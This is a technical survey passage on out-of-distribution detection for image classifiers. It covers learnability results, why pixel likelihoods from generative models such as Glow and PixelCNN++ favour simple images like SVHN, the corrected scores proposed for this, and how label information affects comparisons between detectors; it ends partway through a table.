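Without OOD examples, a detector must rely on assumptions about how OOD data will differ from ID data. Learning theory can show which assumptions would be enough. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies a learner that receives random ID samples and knows a set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, but not which pair is real. OOD detection is learnable if, for every pair in the set, the learner can with high probability get as close as required to the lowest possible error rate.

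Perfect detection is impossible if the same input can be either ID or OOD. Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that when the detector must come from a family of rules with limited complexity, learning can fail even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri removed that limit and let the learner take as many samples as each situation requires, but learning was still impossible.

Any finite set of ID samples leaves gaps. The inputs in a gap may be ID images that the sample happened to miss, or they may be OOD. The learner can receive the same samples in both cases, so it will choose the same rule and be wrong in one of them.

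Stronger assumptions make learning possible. The table separates cases where the required sample size can be fixed in advance from cases where it depends on the unknown distribution.

| Assumption | Sample size fixed in advance | Sample size depends on the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than $\tau$ separates them | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded width | Yes |
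| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes smoothly | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded width | Yes |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | No | No, in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID density | No | Yes |

If the gap between the ID and OOD regions is wider than $\tau$, a detector can accept any input that lies within $\tau$ of a point in the ID sample. This rule never accepts an OOD input, because none can be that close. As the sample grows, the rule covers more of the ID region and wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs. The nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$ and a fixed threshold uses the same rule in feature space.

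These theorems show that no detector that learns only from ID data can be guaranteed to work against every kind of OOD input. They allow a detector to do well on the kinds of OOD images that a benchmark contains. Tuning on an OOD validation set does not restore the general guarantee, because the next OOD images may differ from that set. In Lee and Kang's CIFAR-100 results, for example, fitting a detector on several OOD datasets made it worse on another.

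The positive results may be of little use for ImageNet either, because they could require far more images than it contains. A ResNet-50's feature vector has 2,048 dimensions. If the ID region were a ball of radius $2\tau$ in that space, covering it with balls of radius $\tau$ would take at least $2^{2048}$ samples, and ImageNet has 1.2 million. Nearest-neighbour detectors work with far fewer samples, presumably because the features of real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space.

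## Likelihood-based detectors and why pixel likelihood misleads

Likelihood-based detectors score an image by its probability density under a model fitted to the ID images. They need no class labels, and they follow the literal meaning of "out-of-distribution" more closely than a classifier's confidence does. But when researchers tested modern density models, one trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to images of animals and vehicles. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, most of them accompanied by a corrected score.

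### How a model assigns a density to an image

A colour image of 32×32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, each a whole number from 0 to 255. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN goes through the numbers in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions, so its logarithm is a sum over the $D$ numbers:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$$

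A normalizing flow such as Glow uses an invertible function $f$ to turn the image into a point $z = f(x)$ with the same number of dimensions. The model assumes that $z$ follows a simple distribution, usually a standard normal, and obtains the density of the image from

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x} \right|$$

The second term, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. If $f$ spreads a small neighbourhood of images over a large region of $z$, those images share more probability and have a higher density.

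A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes an image through hidden variables. Computing the image's exact likelihood would require summing over every possible setting of those variables, so the VAE computes a lower bound instead.

Diffusion models add noise to an image in small steps until nothing else is left, and train a network to undo the steps. The noisy versions act as hidden variables, so the usual likelihood is again a lower bound. But the same network also defines a deterministic path from the image $x_0$ to a noise image $x_T$. If $v$ is the velocity along this path, the model works like a flow with infinitely many small steps:

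$$\log p(x_0) = \log p_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot v(x_t, t)\, dt$$

Software has to follow the path numerically and usually estimates the integral with random probes.

| Model | Likelihood available for an image |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Exact probability of the stored pixel values |
| Normalizing flow | Exact density, if pixel values are treated as continuous |
| VAE | Lower bound |
| Diffusion, random denoising steps | Lower bound |
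| Diffusion, deterministic path | Density, up to numerical error |

A likelihood bound that is tighter for some images than for others adds a risk for OOD detection, because it can rank two images in the wrong order even when the model's true likelihoods would rank them correctly.

Papers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

Bits per dimension is the average number of bits that an ideal compression program based on the model would need for each of the $D$ numbers. An uncompressed image takes 8 bits per number. If the density is over pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, 8 must be added to make the result comparable. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so a detector whose scores should be higher for ID images uses the negative of the bits per dimension.

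### Higher likelihood for house numbers

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and scored house numbers from SVHN. They also trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and scored MNIST digits.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
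| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, test | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 uses 1.075 fewer bits per dimension to encode house numbers from SVHN than to encode unseen CIFAR-10 images. Over 3,072 dimensions the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model assigns a typical house number roughly $10^{994}$ times the likelihood of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A Glow model trained on SVHN does not, in turn, give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

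Nalisnick and colleagues published histograms instead of AUROCs. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 8.3% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with both Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. This means that in almost 92% of pairs with one image from each dataset, the SVHN house number has the higher likelihood. Reversing the sign of the score would correct the ranking for these two datasets but make it worse for others. The same models separate CIFAR-10 from random noise perfectly with the original sign, so the reversed score would rank noise as more in-distribution than every CIFAR-10 photograph.

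Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. PixelCNN gave the same result, and its probabilities are exact, so a loose bound can't be the cause. Averaging five Glow models did not help. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. The volume term does not explain the result either. It was higher for house numbers, while the density of $z$ was slightly lower, but a version of Glow with the same volume term for every image still gave house numbers the higher likelihood.

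For this constant-volume version, they could predict the direction of the gap. They approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic curve around the mean image and assumed that both datasets share that mean. The average advantage of the house numbers is then

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_{c=1}^{3} \alpha_c^2 \left( V_c^{\text{CIFAR}} - V_c^{\text{SVHN}} \right)$$

where $V_c$ is the total pixel variance in colour channel $c$, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the distribution of $z$, and $\alpha_c$ depends on the trained weights. The three differences in variance are 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5. All are positive and the $\alpha_c$ enter as squares, so the result is the same for any weights. House numbers vary less around the mean and therefore stay closer to the peak of the density. As a check, Nalisnick and colleagues pulled the pixel values of both datasets towards mid-grey, and the likelihoods rose.

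The difference in variance helps explain why house numbers get a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but not why the gap is so large. Suppose we fit CIFAR-10 with a normal distribution that has the same variance for every pixel and no correlations between pixels. With the variances above, house numbers would have an advantage of only 0.13 bits per dimension. Most of the 1.075 bits must come from something this model leaves out, such as how easily a pixel can be predicted from its neighbours.

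### Image complexity

Serrà and colleagues argue that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. They resized 12 datasets to 32×32 pixels and scored them with models trained on CIFAR-10. Images of one constant colour had the highest likelihood, followed by handwritten characters and digits on plain backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest. They then replaced blocks of pixels in noise images with their average, using larger and larger blocks. The likelihood rose at each step, although only the level of detail had changed.

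They measured each image's complexity by compressing it losslessly and recording the file size in bits per dimension, $L(x)$. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. File size alone, without a density model, gives an AUROC of 7.7% on SVHN, about as bad as Glow's 8.3%.

Their corrected score subtracts the part that file size explains. With the sign that makes high values mean ID, it is

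$$S_{\text{IC}}(x) = \frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} + L(x)$$

A compression program that needs $n$ bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-n}$, so the score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio between the trained model and a general-purpose one. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 in the compressed file, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. The house number has the higher likelihood, but the photograph has the higher corrected score, 1.0 compared with 0.2, because the model has learned structure in the photograph that a general compressor doesn't use.

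The table gives AUROC in percent with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The corrected scores use FLIF, a modern image compressor.

| OOD set | File size alone | Glow, raw | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, raw | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colours | 0.0 | 2.4 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 7.7 | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| CelebA faces | 41.4 | 62.1 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 77.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 54.8 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 |
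| CIFAR-100 | 48.3 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The correction fixes the worst failures. It helps much less with detecting Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10, and with PixelCNN++ it makes detection of Tiny ImageNet worse. Both datasets are hard to detect partly because they share some classes with CIFAR-10.

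Even the 73.6% AUROC for Glow on CIFAR-100 is probably too high, because Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-10's training images as the ID set. When they used CIFAR-10's own test images as the OOD set, the AUROC was 61.8% rather than the expected 50%, so the score partly separates images the model was trained on from images it wasn't. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, these two figures would imply an AUROC of about 63% for unseen CIFAR-10 images against CIFAR-100.

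The AUROC also depends on the compressor. On SVHN with Glow, one comparison gives 97.4% for JPEG2000 and 78.7% for PNG, although two other tables in the same paper give 95.0% for PNG. With Fashion-MNIST as ID and MNIST as OOD, changing from FLIF to JPEG2000 lowers the AUROC from 99.7% to 49.3%.

The correction can also make a working detector fail. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) tests a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, whose raw likelihood separated clothing perfectly from both LSUN scenes and noise. After the complexity correction, the AUROCs fell to 50.8% for scenes and 49.0% for noise. Both kinds of image take many bits under the model and when compressed, so subtracting one count from the other presumably cancelled the signal that had made them easy to detect. The same correction raised the VAE's AUROC on MNIST from 16.5% to 93.2%.

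Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give the mathematical reason why a ratio can help. If $Q$ is the distribution of the OOD images and $P_\theta$ is the model, the average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] = -\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - H(Q)$$

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits $Q$, which is what we need for detection. The entropy $H(Q)$ is the average number of bits needed to encode the images with a perfect model of $Q$. It depends only on $Q$ and is low for simple images. When we subtract the expected log-likelihood under a second model $R$, the entropy cancels and leaves $\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, R) - \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta)$.

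The 2018 figures show the effect of both terms. A Glow model trained on SVHN uses 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN test images, while one trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389. The CIFAR-10 model's poorer fit to SVHN therefore adds at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. But images of house numbers take so few bits, even with a model trained on them, that the CIFAR-10 model's total is still far below the 3.464 bits per dimension it uses for CIFAR-10 images.

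### Background pixels

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide an image into background and content, and attribute misleading likelihoods to the background. An autoregressive model's log-likelihood is a sum over pixels, so a large, predictable background can contribute most of it. In their PixelCNN++ trained on clothing images, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood. MNIST digit images are mostly black, and the AUROC for detecting them by likelihood was only 8.9%.

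Their remedy is a second model that knows only about backgrounds. They train it on copies of the ID images in which a share of the pixel values, usually 10% to 20%, has been replaced at random. The replacements spoil the shapes but leave the overall statistics roughly intact. The score compares the two models:

$$S_{\text{LLR}}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels. In maps of the score, the difference came mostly from pixels on the objects, while the raw likelihood came mostly from the background. The AUROC on MNIST rose to 99.4%. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose from 9.5% to 93.1%, with a standard error of 3.2 points.

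Likelihood can also mislead on data other than images. The idea for the likelihood ratio came from work on bacterial DNA, where the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence strongly affected its likelihood. On new classes of bacteria, the ratio raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%.

The derivation assumes that background and content are independent. A digit is easy to separate from a black background, but a photograph of a forest has no such division. The second model also has settings to tune. For SVHN, Ren and colleagues chose the replacement rate using greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images. This keeps tuning and test images apart, but it still relies on a guess about what OOD images will look like. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) later showed that methods using altered training images as stand-in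 outliers fail on some OOD datasets.

The effects of background and complexity are hard to separate in these experiments because a mostly black image also compresses well. The corrections for the two effects are both likelihood ratios, and both reach about 93% on SVHN with PixelCNN++. The pooled-noise experiment supports complexity, the broader explanation, because those images have no object or background, yet their likelihood still follows their complexity.

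### Typical sets

A third explanation starts from the geometry of high-dimensional space. The log density of a standard normal distribution in $D$ dimensions is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{2}$$

A standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions has its highest density at the origin. Its samples have an average squared length of $D$, so with $D = 3{,}072$ their log density is on average 1,536 nats lower than at the origin (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits). The log densities of the samples have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so the log density at the origin is about 39 standard deviations above the sample average.

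A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but samples almost never fall near it. Nearly all of them lie between 53 and 58 from the origin, and the chance of drawing one at less than half the usual distance is below $10^{-424}$. Samples near the origin are so rare because that region has very little volume. The volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ is proportional to $r^{3071}$, and the product of density and volume is largest at a radius of about 55.

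The shell is an example of a typical set, the region where the log density is close to its average and where almost all the probability lies. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate it with a normal distribution centred on an all-grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample resembles it. They suggest that SVHN images likewise have high density under a model of CIFAR-10 but lie outside its typical set, which would explain why the model never generates house numbers.

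Their test therefore rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of $M$ images, it computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H \right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. The batch is OOD if $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds a threshold, which they set by resampling batches of held-out ID images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two and every batch of ten.

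Most systems have to judge one image at a time, though, and rare anomalies don't arrive in batches. Serrà and colleagues tested a two-sided score for single images, the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average. With Glow, this score had an AUROC of 84.5% on SVHN, but only 45.8% on CelebA, where the raw likelihood had 62.1%. Their comparison with earlier work also lists the typicality test's AUROC on SVHN as 0.420. That figure matches the share of batches flagged at a 1% false alarm rate (42%), which is not an AUROC. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with those two rates would have an AUROC of about 93%.

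The test can miss OOD data whose likelihoods match those of the training data. A Glow model trained on CelebA faces gives CIFAR images nearly the same likelihoods as faces. Over the whole test set, CIFAR images had an average likelihood even closer to that of the training faces than new faces did. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 images.

The grey-image analogy also fits the flow's results poorly, because house numbers have atypical likelihoods but are not simply close to the centre of the normal distribution of $z$. Being near the centre could raise their log density by at most half a nat, or 0.72 bits, per dimension above the average sample, but the observed gap is 1.075 bits. In the 2018 experiments, the density of $z$ was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues also included a test of whether $z$ lies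 on the shell for comparison, and it flagged only 35% of SVHN batches of 25.

### Low density depends on the coordinates

Typical sets and likelihood ratios both start from the model's density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even a perfect density depends on how the data is represented.

Take a one-dimensional standard normal variable $x$ with density $\varphi(x)$. The density is 0.399 at $x = 0$ and 0.00013 at $x = 4$, so the second point looks about 3,000 times as unusual. Now record $z = \Phi(x)$ instead, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function. No information is lost, because anyone can recover $x$ from $z$. A change of coordinates divides the density by the slope of the function, and the slope of $\Phi$ is $\varphi$:

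$$p_Z(z) = \frac{\varphi(x)}{\Phi'(x)} = \frac{\varphi(x)}{\varphi(x)} = 1$$

Every point now has density 1, including the two points, which have become 0.5 and 0.99997. A typicality test also fails, since every point has exactly the average log density. Le Lan and Dinh extend this to any positive density on a convex region, in any number of dimensions. They also show that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the points by density, and can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution the same.

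Ordinary image processing also changes densities. Suppose a camera records brightness $b$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and the software stores $\sqrt{b}$, roughly as many image formats do. This multiplies the density for each pixel by $2\sqrt{b}$, which is 0.4 for a dark pixel with $b = 0.04$ and 1.6 for a bright one with $b = 0.64$. Storing $\sqrt{b}$ instead of $b$ therefore raises the log-likelihood of a uniformly bright image by 2 bits per dimension relative to a uniformly dark one, almost twice the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

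Discrete models such as PixelCNN are partly protected, because relabeling a pixel's 256 possible values doesn't change their probabilities. The number of levels and the image size still affect the likelihood.

Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios for this reason, but a ratio requires choosing a second distribution, and that choice is an assumption about where anomalies come from. Using raw density involves the same kind of choice implicitly, because it is equivalent to using a ratio in which anomalies are uniformly distributed over the chosen coordinates.

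### Errors in the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think the models are wrong. They argue that CIFAR-10 would never include an image of a house number, however many photographs someone added to it. The true density of CIFAR-10 at such an image is therefore zero, and a perfect model would reject every such image.

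Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider what follows if the typical-set account is right and house numbers do have a high density under the true distribution. The two kinds of image would then overlap, and no detector could separate them perfectly. A deliberately wrong model could also detect OOD images better than the true one. If $p$ is the true ID density and $q$ is the OOD density, a model proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$ gives the best possible AUROC for that pair, while $p$ generally does not. They find these consequences implausible for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and suspect that the corrected scores work by compensating for errors in the model.

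Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue instead that a failed likelihood test does not necessarily mean the model fits badly. Le Lan and Dinh object specifically to the zero density, because adding even slight normally distributed noise to CIFAR-10 makes its density positive everywhere, including at images of house numbers.

The objection is correct but doesn't explain the measurements. If the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 256, and a house number differs from the nearest possible CIFAR-10 picture by 50 levels per pixel, the house number's log density would be about 3.8 million nats below the picture's. Glow instead puts house numbers about 2,300 nats above typical CIFAR-10 images. The model is wrong by a huge amount whether the true density is zero or just tiny. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem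 concede a similar point about their own account, that with no overlap and a perfect model, the KL divergence would be infinite and would outweigh any difference in entropy.

Averaging five models made no difference, so ordinary training noise, which would vary between models, is an unlikely source of the error. Another ensemble score, WAIC, subtracts the models' disagreement from their average. Its developers reported an AUROC of 76.6% for clothing against digits, but Ren and colleagues measured 22.1% with five models, and Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance either. The models seem to share the same error. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe a likely source of the error in flows, which learn how neighbouring pixels relate in images generally but little that is specific to the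 training set. Such a model would give a high likelihood to any smooth image.

These explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Misestimation explains why the model assigns SVHN images any appreciable density, and complexity explains why this error raises their likelihood more than that of traffic signs or noise. The typical-set account is the weakest for this pair of datasets, although its geometry is correct and its two-sided test catches some images that a one-sided threshold accepts.

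A better density model would remove the error in principle, but it would not give a detector that works on all OOD data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that any score computed from a single image does no better than chance on some OOD distribution, even if the true ID density is known. For example, under a standard normal distribution, all points at the same distance from the origin have the same density. If an OOD source matches the distances of real samples but always points in one direction, its log densities have the same distribution as those of the real samples. The AUROC is therefore 50%, even though the directions clearly differ.

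### What has been tested on ImageNet

The best-known ImageNet results for pixel likelihood use photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on such images in 2018. It gave higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and especially SVHN than to ImageNet, as the variances predict, since ImageNet has the highest variance of the four. In 2019, they applied the typicality test to an ImageNet-trained Glow at a false alarm rate of 1%:

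| Batch size | SVHN batches flagged | CIFAR-10 batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 2% |
| 10 | 100% | 20% |
| 25 | 100% | 74% |

Two CIFAR-10 images together were almost indistinguishable from ImageNet photographs by their likelihood.

All the corrected scores above date from 2019 to 2021, before NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, and OpenOOD v1.5 omits likelihood-based detectors. The newer comparisons described earlier, by Rozumnyi and colleagues, Krumpl and colleagues, and Lee and Kang, test detectors that use the features or outputs of trained networks. They include no AUROC for pixel likelihood on the same images.

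The small-image results suggest that raw likelihood would probably be close to chance on NINCO. Near-OOD photographs resemble ImageNet's in complexity, much as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, where the raw AUROC was 53% to 58%. On Textures or iNaturalist, the AUROC could be far above or below 50%, depending on whether the pictures are more or less detailed than ImageNet's. Resizing and compression would matter more than they do for a classifier, because both remove fine detail and so raise the likelihood.

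Invertible generative classifiers use a flow to fit a separate density for each class. They label an image with the class that makes it most probable, and can sum the weighted class densities to score it for OOD detection. Researchers have trained them on full-size ImageNet photographs, so scale is no longer an obstacle. But good classification doesn't guarantee a useful density. A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits of information, so knowing the class can improve the average log-likelihood by at most 10 bits. A 224×224 photograph has 150,528 values, which would take about 450,000 bits at 3 bits each. A model can therefore achieve an excellent likelihood while capturing almost nothing about what the picture shows.

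Diffusion models also handle ImageNet at full size and allow new scores. A detector can use the likelihood bound, the density from the deterministic path, or the error the network makes when it restores an image after a chosen amount of noise. The restoration error at high noise levels depends more on the overall layout of the picture, which might avoid some of the bias towards fine detail. Many of these models work on compressed codes from another network instead of pixels, so their densities are defined over those codes and can't be compared with pixel likelihoods. These scores can also require a lot of computation. The ImageNet test in OpenOOD v1.5 has about 133,000 images, so a score that needs 100 network evaluations per image would take about 13 million evaluations.

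A convincing test of a diffusion score from 2025 or 2026 would train on ImageNet-1K alone, process the ID and OOD files identically, and report AUROC separately for NINCO and each of the other standard sets. It would also include compressed file size as a baseline, which takes almost no compute. On small images, file size reproduced most of what pixel likelihood measured, so only a comparison on the same photographs can show whether a larger model has learned more. Fitting the density to a backbone's features is easier to scale, but the detector then depends on any labels used to train the backbone.

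## Comparing detectors that use different labels

A softmax detector on ImageNet depends on 1.2 million labelled photographs, whereas a density model of the pixels can be fitted to the same photographs without the labels. If the softmax detector has the higher AUROC, the cause could be its scoring method, its use of labels or both. Many published comparisons don't separate these causes, because label information can reach a detector in several ways.

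### Where label information enters

The table sorts the main detector families by which labels they can use. A self-supervised backbone learns from unlabelled images by solving an artificial task, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture.

| Detector family | Labels used to train the backbone | ID labels in the score | Information about other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel density | No backbone | None | None |
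| Nearest neighbour or feature density, self-supervised backbone | None | None | Sometimes, in unlabelled pretraining images |
| Nearest neighbour or feature density, supervised backbone | ID labels, often ImageNet-21K labels too | None | Sometimes, in pretraining labels |
| Softmax, maximum logit, energy, ViM | The same | Through the classifier's last layer | The same |
| Mahalanobis, class-conditional density | The same | Through class means or predicted classes | The same |
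| Outlier Exposure, extra "outside" class | ID labels | Through the classifier's last layer | Auxiliary images marked as OOD |
| CLIP with ID class names | Captions | Names of the ID classes | Captions of other things |
| CLIP with ID and outside names | Captions | Names of the ID classes | Captions, plus names of outside classes |

Even a density model fitted to raw pixels uses a little label information, because someone has to choose the in-distribution images. ImageNet's photographs, for example, were included because people judged that they showed one of its classes.

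Researchers often describe a score as label-free when only its last step ignores the labels. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the features of classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, the mixture needs no class labels, which is useful when most training images have none. In one experiment, the classifier had only 100 labelled images per class. But the features came from a network trained with class labels, so the detector as a whole still used them.

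### A green circle

Suppose the training images are red and blue circles and squares, and the test image is a green circle. If the labels are shapes, the image shows a known class in a new colour, so it is ID. If the labels are colours, green is a new class, so the image is OOD. A density model fitted without labels gives the green circle the same score in both cases, because the training images are the same. If the threshold is set using held-out red and blue images, the detector either accepts the green circle in both cases or rejects it in both, so it must be wrong in one of them.

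AUROC shows the same conflict. Suppose the test also includes red triangles, which are OOD if the labels are shapes and ID if they are colours. With $S$ as the detector's score, the AUROCs for separating green circles from red triangles are

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{shape}} = P(S_{\text{green circle}} > S_{\text{red triangle}}), \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{colour}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{shape}}$$

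with ties counting one half. A label-free detector that reaches 90% on one benchmark gets 10% on the other, and its average is always 50%. A detector that uses the labels could in principle reach 100% on both.

This problem mostly doesn't show up in standard benchmarks because their ID test images look like the training images. For example, if the ID images are ordinary red and blue shapes, a density estimated without labels can correctly rank them above both green circles and red triangles.

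A label-free detector can also miss a difference that matters. SimCLR, a common self-supervised method, trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, usually including copies with changed colours or in greyscale. This training favours features that don't depend on colour, so a network trained on the coloured shapes may give green circles the same features as red ones. If the labels are colours, a detector using those features cannot find the new class.

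Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call this failure label blindness. (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues behind OpenOOD and ImageNet-OOD.) In their theorem, an image $x$ has two independent parts, such as shape and colour. A network learns features $z$ for an artificial task $y_s$ that depends only on shape, and training minimises

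$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y_s)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another, and $\beta$ sets the trade-off between short features and useful ones. Information about colour would increase the first term without helping with the task, so the best features contain none. Choosing ID images by colour doesn't change this, because colour and shape are independent. A detector that uses these features therefore can't detect a new colour better than chance.

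The theorem assumes that training removes everything the task doesn't need. Real networks often keep more, so Yang and colleagues tested how far the problem occurs in practice. They took three datasets, held out a random quarter of the classes as OOD, and trained on the rest. ID and OOD images therefore came from the same source and could look very similar, like one person's face with two expressions. These are AUROC figures in percent, averaged over three random splits:

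| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability, supervised network | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| Nearest neighbour, SimCLR features | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Distance from the mean, SimCLR features | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Error in restoring hidden parts, diffusion model | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |

The label-free detectors were close to chance on faces and cars. The supervised softmax score beat the best of them by 14 to 16 points in each column, although an AUROC of about 70% is still weak.

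These were ResNet-50s and diffusion models working on 64×64-pixel images, so a large self-supervised backbone might do better. SimCLR also did reasonably well when the held-out classes came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, where the classes look less alike. Yang and colleagues accept label-free detection when the differences it misses do no harm. For example, a scanner that only has to find disease of any kind can treat a new disease like the known ones.

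### Fitting a density to features

Most ImageNet test sets differ from the ID images more obviously than one facial expression differs from another. A label-free score with a good backbone can do well on these sets. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* by estimating density over features instead of pixels.

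One method trains a small diffusion model on the feature vectors that a fixed backbone produces from the ImageNet training images. For a test image, it follows the model's deterministic path from the features to noise and computes the features' log density, as described earlier for pixels. Because a feature vector is much shorter than an image, training takes about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the model then scores about 1,500 feature vectors per second.

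A second version computes $\log p(z \mid c)$ instead of $\log p(z)$, where $c$ is the class that the supervised classifier predicts for the image. If the classifier labels an unfamiliar cat "lynx", this version compares the cat's features with those of other images that the classifier labels "lynx".

The table shows results for a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labels, in percent. They are averages over OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O.

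| Score | ID labels in the score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | No | 92.51 | 39.20 |
| Feature density | No | 95.18 | 22.83 |
| Maximum softmax probability | Yes | 89.40 | 41.65 |
| Energy | Yes | 94.90 | 22.43 |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | 96.02 | 19.45 |
| ViM | Yes | 96.23 | 18.07 |
| Feature density, given the predicted class | Yes | 96.35 | 17.06 |

Adding the predicted class to the density raised AUROC by 1.2 points and cut the share of accepted OOD images by a quarter. Since the backbone and the type of density stay the same, this is a fairly clean measure of what class information adds to the score. It does not measure how much the whole detector gains from labels, because the detector with an AUROC of 95.18% also uses features that the ViT learned from labels.

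The density still beat the softmax score by almost six points when it didn't use the predicted class. Using labels in the score therefore doesn't guarantee a better detector, even on the same backbone.

The class-conditional density leads ViM by only 0.12 points. Ding and colleagues also tested five other supervised networks, and ViM led on all of them, by 1.5 to 8.1 points. They suggest that the longer feature vectors of convolutional networks are harder to model. This cannot fully explain the result, because one of the five, DeiT, has the same architecture and feature length as the ViT.

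The experiment used three self-supervised networks to remove the labels from the backbone as well. MAE learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image, and DINO learns to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. DINOv2 is a later version trained on 142 million images. The table adds the two supervised transformers for comparison and gives average AUROC in percent. The residual score is the part of ViM that doesn't use logits.

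| Backbone | Labels used in training | Nearest neighbour | Residual | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
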